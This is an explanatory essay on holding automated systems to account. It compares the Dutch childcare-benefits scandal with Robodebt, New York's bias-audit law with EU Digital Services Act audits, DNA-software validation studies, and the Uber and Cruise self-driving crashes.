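The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance in advance towards the cost of childcare. For years it was very strict about mistakes. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, even if only a small amount was missing, might have to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials also labelled many parents as fraudsters on weak evidence, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans.

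Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system included a model that learned from past cases. It gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The officials were not told why the model had selected a file, so they could hardly have explained the choice to the parent. Parents could also come under investigation without being selected by the model, because investigators targeted all the customers of particular childminding agencies at once. The ruinous demands for repayment came from the administration's reading of the law rather than from the model.

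Outside assessments went differently in the Netherlands than in Australia. The Dutch national ombudsman got the essentials right in an August 2017 report on more than 200 families, which found that the administration had treated them unfairly and recommended compensation. An internal legal adviser had also recommended compensation that March, but the administration did not follow the advice, and parliament only saw the adviser's memo in 2020. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Unlike the Australian tribunal's decisions, its rulings had general effect, and lower courts followed them, which made things worse for parents. Binding precedent would have helped Robodebt's victims because the tribunal mostly had the law right.

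The political consequences were much greater in the Netherlands than in Australia. A junior finance minister resigned in December 2019. A year later, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself in its report *Unprecedented Injustice*. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's entire cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The state also promised affected parents at least €30,000 each.

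The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration twice, in December 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and in April 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Each fine was a few million euros. These were real penalties from an independent regulator, but the money stayed within the state because a government department paid it to the treasury.

Prosecutors never opened a criminal case. In 2020 the finance ministry reported its own tax administration to them for possible discrimination and for demanding money that officials knew people did not owe. In January 2021 the prosecutors declined to investigate because the tax administration is part of the Dutch state, which is immune from prosecution. They also saw no grounds for suspecting individual officials of a crime. The immunity goes back to a 1994 Supreme Court judgment about pollution at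 a military airbase. The court reasoned that the state acts in the general interest and that ministers answer to parliament for its conduct. The rule therefore relies on political accountability. Parliament did force the government out over the tax administration's conduct, but only after the practice had gone on for many years.

### Whom each country missed

Of the four strategies for dealing with the problem of many hands, Australia relied mainly on corporate and individual accountability, and the Netherlands on corporate and collective accountability.

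| Strategy | Australia | The Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | Refunds, cancelled debts and two class-action settlements | Compensation for parents and two data protection fines, but no prosecution |
| Hierarchical | Findings against two former department heads, without a penalty | Resignation of a junior minister |
| Collective | None | Resignation of the whole cabinet |
| Individual | Disciplinary findings against ten other officials and corruption findings against two | None in the criminal courts |

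No minister received a penalty in any of Australia's formal proceedings. The disciplinary code applies only to public servants, and the anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to notice that he was getting misleading advice. The Royal Commission had been harsher on him. In the sealed chapter, Holmes rejected part of his evidence as untrue and raised the possibility that he had dishonestly avoided an obvious question.

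The Dutch cabinet's resignation did not hold officials accountable. A cabinet is one of the few bodies that Bovens thought collective accountability might suit. But the resignation treated all the ministers alike, whether or not they had dealt with childcare benefits, and it did not show who in the tax administration had shelved the adviser's memo. Thompson complained that a leader's resignation tends to end the search for others responsible. That was only partly true here, since parliament held a further inquiry into the state's fraud policies, which reported in 2024. The resignation also affected the ministers less than it seemed to, because an election was due two months later and Rutte went on to form another government with the same four parties.

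## Mandatory audits in New York City and under the EU's Digital Services Act

Nothing stopped the Australian government from launching Robodebt without a proper evaluation, but lawmakers have made outside assessments compulsory for some other systems. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to be audited every year for compliance with the act. The two laws differ most in what has to happen after the audit. An employer in New York can publish a bad result and take no further action, whereas a platform in the EU has to answer its auditor in writing, and the answer goes to a regulator that can impose very large fines.

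### What New York requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. These tools use machine learning or statistics to score, classify or recommend people, and they largely steer or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. A typical example reads CVs and ranks the applicants. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer can usually refuse.

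The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, a table of results by sex and race, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

An employer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use and each failure to notify a candidate counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law.

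All of these penalties are for skipping the audit, the summary or the notice. On paper, then, the law meets Lindberg's minimum for accountability, a penalty for staying silent. Bovens would also ask what consequences can follow from the content of the account, and the law provides none.

### Working out an impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool puts 50 of the men and 30 of the women through to an interview. The selection rates are 50% and 30%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, which gives 1 for men and 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6 for women. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

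American agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb that doesn't settle whether an employer has broken the law, but 0.6 is well below it. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could post the 0.6 on its website and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but somebody else would have to enforce them.

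Missing data can make a good ratio misleading. The city's rules include an example in which a tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white one was 0.84. The calculation leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the ratio would drop below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined real audits for this problem and found that many of the tools could be violating the rule once people with missing data were taken into account.

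Pooling is another difficulty. DCWP lets an audit combine data from several employers, even if they used the tool to hire for different kinds of jobs. Imagine a tool that screens for two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 160 of 200 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Analyst job | 60 of 300 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 220 of 500 (44%) | 208 of 500 (41.6%) | 0.95 |

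Group B does badly when applying for either job, but its pooled figure looks excellent because more of its members applied for the job that was easier to get. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

The median is also an odd threshold for tools that give scores. An employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants cares little about who scored above the median, and two groups can have equal shares above it even if one has hardly anyone in the top 5%.

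### Why the law binds the employer and not the vendor

Most employers lease these tools from software companies, which train the models and know how they work. Yet DCWP's guide makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for the audit. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues of how employers responded to the law, gives two reasons. A city can regulate employers within its boundaries but not developers based elsewhere. And American discrimination law focuses on the moment when an employer judges a candidate, in which the software company usually takes no direct part.

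Both reasons make legal sense, but the law puts the duty on the employer, the party that knows least about the tool. Neither the employer nor the auditor it hires normally has access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of the model. In practice, vendors often organise an audit themselves and pass it on to their customers. DCWP allows this, provided an employer already using the tool has contributed its own data. This is the problem of many hands again, and New York deals with it by placing the duty on the party it can reach.

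The employer also decides whether the law applies to it. Under DCWP's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software on the same applicants, and only one would need an audit if the other said its recruiters gave the score and the interview equal weight, which outsiders have no way to check.

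### What researchers found on employers' websites

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They searched as a determined job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers of, for example, shop or warehouse staff.

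Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know how many of the 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have had an audit done and hidden the result. The researchers call this public ignorance "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere.

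Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that in their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. These accounts are recollections rather than counts, but they fit the incentives. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, so a cautious lawyer might well advise it not to publish and to risk the penalty.

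A longer search did not produce very different results. Gerchick and colleagues searched from July 2023 until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry survey suggests that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. The law doesn't cover all such software, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure law-breaking either. Some companies also replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. The city keeps no public archive, so anyone who wanted to compare those companies' results from year to year would have had to save copies.

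### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, which are a poor way to enforce a law of this kind because a rejected applicant usually can't tell that software was involved, let alone whether the employer should have had it audited. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the agency's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and concluded in a December 2025 report that it was ineffective.

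The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools were misrouted and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. DCWP had received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

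The agency had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. Nobody has ruled on these. DCWP had taken the 32 companies from lists, compiled by researchers at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published an audit. The city therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply and did not check the much larger group that had published nothing.

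*Null Compliance* partly blames the law for this, which it says gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller found instead that DCWP was allowed to look for violations on its own initiative but rarely did. DCWP replied that it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is a weak defense, because an agency that checks only the employers who come forward won't find much evidence about the rest. DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, promising better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt report these refusals plainly, though they work for a consultancy that sells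 bias audits and so have an interest in stricter enforcement.

The agency has changed since then. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became its commissioner early in 2026, and the new mayor has given it more money and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech that autumn, Levine promised to apply existing laws to AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). None of this is a penalty under Local Law 144. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described tighter enforcement of that law as possible if the agency followed the Comptroller's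 advice.

Cunningham and Witt also describe two states that have taken other approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, so employers can be liable for the result itself. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows much of New York's framework and keeps the notices but drops the compulsory audit. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's own bias testing when they hear a discrimination claim. Unlike New York's law, which gives employers a reason to hide their test results, this gives them a reason to test.

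### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act sets rules for online services in the EU, with extra duties for platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million users there each month. Among other things, these large services must assess the risks they create, explain how their recommendation systems work and keep a public archive of advertisements. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act and kept any commitments it made under codes of conduct. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

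The auditor concludes with an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor adds recommendations and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt a written report on how it will carry them out. It may reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and say what it will do instead. The company sends the audit report and its own report to the European Commission and a national regulator, and later publishes both without confidential information. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the act.

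| | Local Law 144 | Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obtain the audit | The employer or employment agency that uses the tool | The platform or search engine |
| What the auditor examines | The tool's selection or scoring rates by sex and race | The company's compliance with its legal duties |
| Who receives the results | The employer, with a summary for the public | The Commission, a national regulator and, in part, the public |
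| Duty to respond to the findings | None | A written reply within a month, with reasons for any refusal |
| Largest penalty | $1,500 per violation, for a missing audit, summary or notice | 6% of worldwide turnover, for breaking the act |

Article 37 meets most of Bovens's conditions for accountability. The audit examines the company's conduct, the company has to explain itself, and the Commission, which receives the explanation, can judge and punish. This is a case of diagonal accountability because the auditor itself cannot punish anyone. The duty to reply may be the article's most useful feature, because a company that rejects a recommendation in writing can hardly claim later that it was unaware of the problem.

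The Commission can also act without waiting for an auditor, as it did with X, formerly Twitter. It opened formal proceedings in December 2023. In July 2024 it announced its preliminary view that X had broken the act in three ways: its blue "verified" badge, available to anyone who paid for a subscription, misled users; its archive of advertisements was inadequate; and it obstructed researchers seeking access to public data. The first yearly audits under the act were not due until the end of August 2024, so no audit can have prompted the case or supplied its original charges. The Commission later fined X on all three grounds, and X's audits might have contributed to the later stages of the case.

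The audits can still be useful, because the Commission can investigate only a few companies at a time and an audit covers duties it has not yet investigated. But the case against X is evidence of what a regulator can do with its own investigative powers, and offers very little evidence of what the audits required by Article 37 add to them.

### Who holds the auditor to account

Under both laws, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and each law has rules meant to limit that incentive.

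Under New York's rules, an auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if it has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. DCWP neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers and employment agencies, so an auditor that does sloppy work exposes its client to a penalty but does not itself violate that law. The Digital Services Act is stricter. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

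Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, doubt that rules like these make an auditor an outsider. They class anyone with a contract with the audited company as an "internal" auditor, explicitly including the independent auditors of Article 37. "External" auditors, such as journalists, academics and campaign groups, have no contract and choose their own targets. Internal auditors get access to data and staff but tend to work towards limiting the company's liability. External auditors can investigate whatever harms they think matter, but they often lack the information they need, and companies may retaliate against them. Outside reviewers of frontier AI developers face the same choice between access and independence.

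One remedy is to give auditors a supervisor, and California's legislature has considered two bills along these lines. In its 2025 version, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors more answerable by requiring them to enrol with a state agency and giving the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as drafted that year, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers with a certificate some protection in court. That protection would raise the stakes of the certifiers' work considerably, since a lenient certifier would weaken the claims of people who were later harmed.

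### Audits that met the standard and missed its purpose

Another common remedy is a detailed standard for auditors to follow. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied how well one such standard works in a field where mistakes can send people to prison.

Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA from crime scenes, especially mixtures from several people. An analyst enters the crime scene sample, the suspect's sample and some judgements of their own, such as how many people contributed. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the DNA fits the hypothesis that the suspect was a contributor with how well it fits the hypothesis that the suspect was not. According to its makers, one leading program, STRmix, had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide by March 2025.

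A laboratory must test such a program under its own conditions before using it in real cases. The tests should show the range of samples for which the results are reliable, such as the maximum number of contributors. Jin and colleagues treat these studies as audits, but the studies are less independent than the audits in New York because the laboratory that wants to use the software also runs the study. ASB 018, an American standard from 2020, lists what a study must contain.

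The researchers compared five published studies with the standard's formal requirements and with the goals behind them. All five could pass as compliant but fell short of the goals. The standard's developers wanted laboratories to restrict the use of the software wherever it had failed in testing, but the studies avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. The standard was also supposed to cover the whole process, including the people who operate the software, but the studies mostly measured the software alone. The studies left out details an outsider would need to check their claims. Jin and colleagues trace much of this to the standard's wording, because a laboratory required to "address" or "consider" a factor can do so with hardly any testing.

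Five reports are a small sample, and the researchers worked from documents without observing the laboratories. But audits in this field do reach a forum with power. Federal judges have excluded DNA results because the sample lay outside the range that the laboratory had tested, and a good audit should make such rulings possible. In another case, a court treated compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the evidence. If a compliant study can leave out the limits, the judge in such a case may be relying on a certificate that means much less than it appears to. An inadequate evaluation here might help to convict somebody, whereas the hospital in the earlier example could at most ignore a bad evaluation of its triage model.

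### Audits that expire

Even a good audit describes a system at one point in time. New York City lets an employer rely on an audit for a year. That seems reasonable for software that stays the same, but more and more companies build their tools on large language models rented from an AI provider, which can change or withdraw the model at any time.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how long an audit of such a model stays valid, using investment decisions rather than hiring. Language models from five providers read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 queries in total.

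Of the four models audited in the first round, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the service used for the audit. The fourth had the same name but behaved differently. Its preference for founders from elite universities was about four fifths of its 2025 size. The preference appeared in all 16 runs across models and dates, including those of the successor models, but its size and the way it showed up changed. An auditor who had reported in 2025 that these models favoured elite graduates would still have been right in 2026, but the published figures would have described models that no longer existed or no longer behaved that way.

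The company using the model may not notice that it has changed. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, in documents they could edit at any time. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider had missed its own deadline. This weakens an assumption behind most audit laws, that whoever is responsible for a system also decides when it changes. Facchini proposes repeating an audit whenever the model changes instead of once a year, and requiring providers to identify the exact version that produced each response. A company that runs a model on its own computers can avoid the problem by not changing it. New York's law, however, gives the city no authority over the providers, for the same reason it gives none over the vendors.

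### Whether auditing becomes a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power raised a more general doubt about auditing long before anyone audited AI. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of the public sector. Auditors could rarely judge the quality of medical care or teaching directly, so they checked whether the organisation had systems for controlling its own quality. Organisations responded by producing paperwork auditors could check. Power thought such audits can become "rituals of verification" that reassure the public without revealing much about the work. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people tend to demand more auditing and seldom ask whether auditing works.

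Power's description fits the Digital Services Act better than Local Law 144. A platform's auditor spends much of the audit on procedures and documents, which a company could become very skilled at producing. A bias audit measures what the tool did to real applicants, which is close to what Power found missing. New York's audits risk becoming a ritual because no consequences depend on the results. The genotyping studies also contain real measurements, but the laboratories did not use them to set limits.

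AI auditors mostly accept that many audits are poor, but they blame the conditions in which they work. Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors under Local Law 144 complained that they could not get the data they needed, and worried that the law's vagueness would allow unscrupulous people to pick flattering results. On this view, the law needs to give auditors a better mandate, with guaranteed access and criteria clear enough for them to say whether a system passed. AI auditing is young, and financial auditing also took a long time to acquire standards and supervision. The argument is persuasive about access, and the DNA studies support the point about vague criteria. It is less persuasive about consequences, because even a perfect bias audit with a clear result of 0.6 would leave a New York employer free to keep using the system.

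The wider record of AI audits is mixed. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups. Only some led to anything that could count as accountability, such as a recall, a redesign, a change in company policy or a ban. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 people who do or support audits. They found plenty of tools for testing systems, but far fewer for discovering harms, or for communicating results and pressing for change. Some of the audits that did change things had no legal mandate. Academics and journalists with no contract or right of access carried out early studies of facial recognition and of software that predicts reoffending. Campaigners took up their findings, and in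 some cases the companies altered their products.

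## Self-driving car crashes: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

The audits that New York City and the EU require take place on a schedule, whether or not a system has harmed anyone. After a crash, investigators start from the harm and work back to the decisions that led to it. In March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. Federal investigators found serious faults in how Uber managed safety, but the courts punished only the employee in the driver's seat. Within weeks of its crash, Cruise lost its permission to run driverless cars in California, and it later paid penalties mainly for leaving information out of its reports.

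### The last six seconds in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was approaching at about 45 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to supervise the system and take over in an emergency.

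The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened from the car's records. The timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the system or the operator did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
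| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle and predicts that she will not enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | The system classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision but holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually |
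| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians.

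Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the danger or the operator time to take over, but Vasquez got no warning during that second, in which the car travelled about 60 feet. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would only slow gently, even though braking hard would have softened the impact.

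The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking from the factory. It was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the others. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

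### What the Board found about Uber, the operator and Arizona

Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations was in charge of safety but had no experience managing it. About five months before the crash, the unit went from two operators per car to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). The remaining operator had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet, which meant occasionally looking away.

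Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though they had identified 18 operators between April 2017 and February 2018 who broke the company's ban on using phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Vasquez was not among the 18. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

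On the night of the crash, the safety driver's account was streaming a television show to her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no activity then. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the show and had been looking at work messages. The National Transportation Safety Board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

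Arizona did not require companies that tested with a person in the car, as Uber did, to apply to the state or explain how they would manage the risks. California required a permit for this kind of testing, and 62 companies held one by early 2019. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but the state had not changed its requirements when the Board reported 20 months later, so any other company could test there as Uber had. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety. Only 16 had done so, and NHTSA did not evaluate their assessments.

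The Board said the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised operators weakly and lacked measures against their complacency, all of which the Board blamed on an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which the Board thought might have been due to drugs.

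### An investigator that cannot punish

The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and documents, and it can publish findings that embarrass anyone involved, including other government agencies. But it cannot fine a company, withdraw a permit or prosecute anybody. Its rules describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and federal law forbids using its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Lawyers can still use the factual material its investigators gather, so the ban mainly keeps juries from seeing the Board's conclusions about cause.

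The usual argument for this separation is that people are more candid when the investigator isn't building a case against them. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department took part in the investigation as formal parties, and Uber handed over comprehensive data from the car. The separation serves learning better than it serves Bovens's other two purposes of accountability. Learning is also the reason some people want a similar investigator for AI accidents.

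The Board's investigation seems to have worked reasonably well on Uber itself. The company stopped all road tests the day after the crash and commissioned an outside review. When it resumed testing that December, it put two operators in each car, monitored their attention in real time and kept to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It had also set up a safety department, removed the one-second delay and made Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own system. Most of these changes came before the Board published its report, though investigators had been telling the company about problems as they found them. It is hard to say how much the changes were due to the Board and how much to Uber's own reviews, the suspension in Arizona and the bad publicity.

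The Board had less influence on the governments involved. It recommended that NHTSA make the safety assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona require an application with a risk management plan before any test. These were requests, and the NTSB (2019) wrote to NHTSA that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days". NHTSA (2020) replied on the 86th day. In June 2021, NHTSA required the industry to report crashes, which the next case depends on, but these reports come after the harm, and the Board had wanted safety plans checked beforehand.

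This is diagonal accountability, much as with an ombudsman. In the Tempe case, any consequences were up to the prosecutors and the civil courts.

### Who the prosecutors charged

A prosecutor from another Arizona county decided whether to charge Uber, because the county where the crash happened had a conflict of interest. In March 2019 she concluded that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable, and gave almost no reasons in public. The NTSB did not publish its findings on Uber's safety culture until eight months later.

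In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her plea avoided a trial, where her lawyers could have questioned Uber's managers about the second operator or the disabled brakes. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of her death, which removed the most obvious route to a civil trial.

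Uber explained itself at length to the NTSB, but the NTSB had no power to punish it, and Uber never had to explain itself to a criminal court that could. The only thing a public authority took from Uber was its permission to test in Arizona, and Uber had already stopped testing by then.

### The moral crumple zone, and how far it fits

Vasquez may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, protecting the technology and its maker. The term applies when people hold responsible an operator who had only limited control over what the system did. Her main historical examples are the nuclear accident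 at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, official accounts stressed human error by operators who were struggling with confusing information from their machines.

Vasquez is a less sympathetic case, and her conviction doesn't look like a mistake. She had a clear view of the road and enough time to act, she only had to brake to stop the car, and she knew the rule against phones. She meets Thompson's test for individual responsibility fairly easily. Employing supervisors as a safeguard would also be pointless if they could excuse themselves by pointing to the design of the system.

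But others were also to blame, and no one held them accountable for much of their part in the crash. The Board reviewed decades of research and found consistent evidence that people are very poor at supervising automation, and that they get worse as the system becomes more reliable because they stop expecting it to fail. Vasquez had watched the car complete the same loop dozens of times. Uber still made her attention the main protection against a fatal mistake, after removing the second operator and disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Its managers had reason to know that operators didn't always pay attention, since they had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule.

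If Vasquez had instead looked down at the tablet for a few seconds to record an event, as her job sometimes required, Herzberg might still have died, and prosecutors would have had hardly anything to charge Vasquez with. The design would have been just as dangerous, which makes the share of responsibility held by the people behind it easier to see. Yet Arizona's prosecutors held only one person individually accountable. In this case, then, Elish's idea is more convincing as a criticism of how the authorities distributed the blame than as a defence of the operator.

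### What Cruise showed the regulators, and what it left out

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

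Cruise could fairly say that the human driver had caused the first collision, but its account to NHTSA of the dragging that followed led to a criminal case. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing. That afternoon, the company filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to cover events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it did not correct the written report, even in a further report ten days after the crash.

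California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, had a similar experience. According to a summary of the documents by Luu, a software engineer, the department complained that the video Cruise played for it ended before the dragging. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise believed it had shown the department the whole video and only later discovered the streaming problem.

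Most of this comes from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who were to brief the regulators, and those colleagues found out while watching the video in the meetings. Even then, nobody mentioned it. The company preferred to let the "video speak for itself", according to the review, as quoted in another Fortune (2024) article. Journalists saw only an incomplete video because Cruise was intent on shifting the blame to the other driver.

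In Bovens's terms, Cruise had supplied data without an explanation. NHTSA had the complete video within a day of the crash, but Cruise unreasonably left the regulator to discover the worst part of the incident for itself. A developer would be doing much the same if it published thousands of pages of test logs without pointing out the one alarming result.

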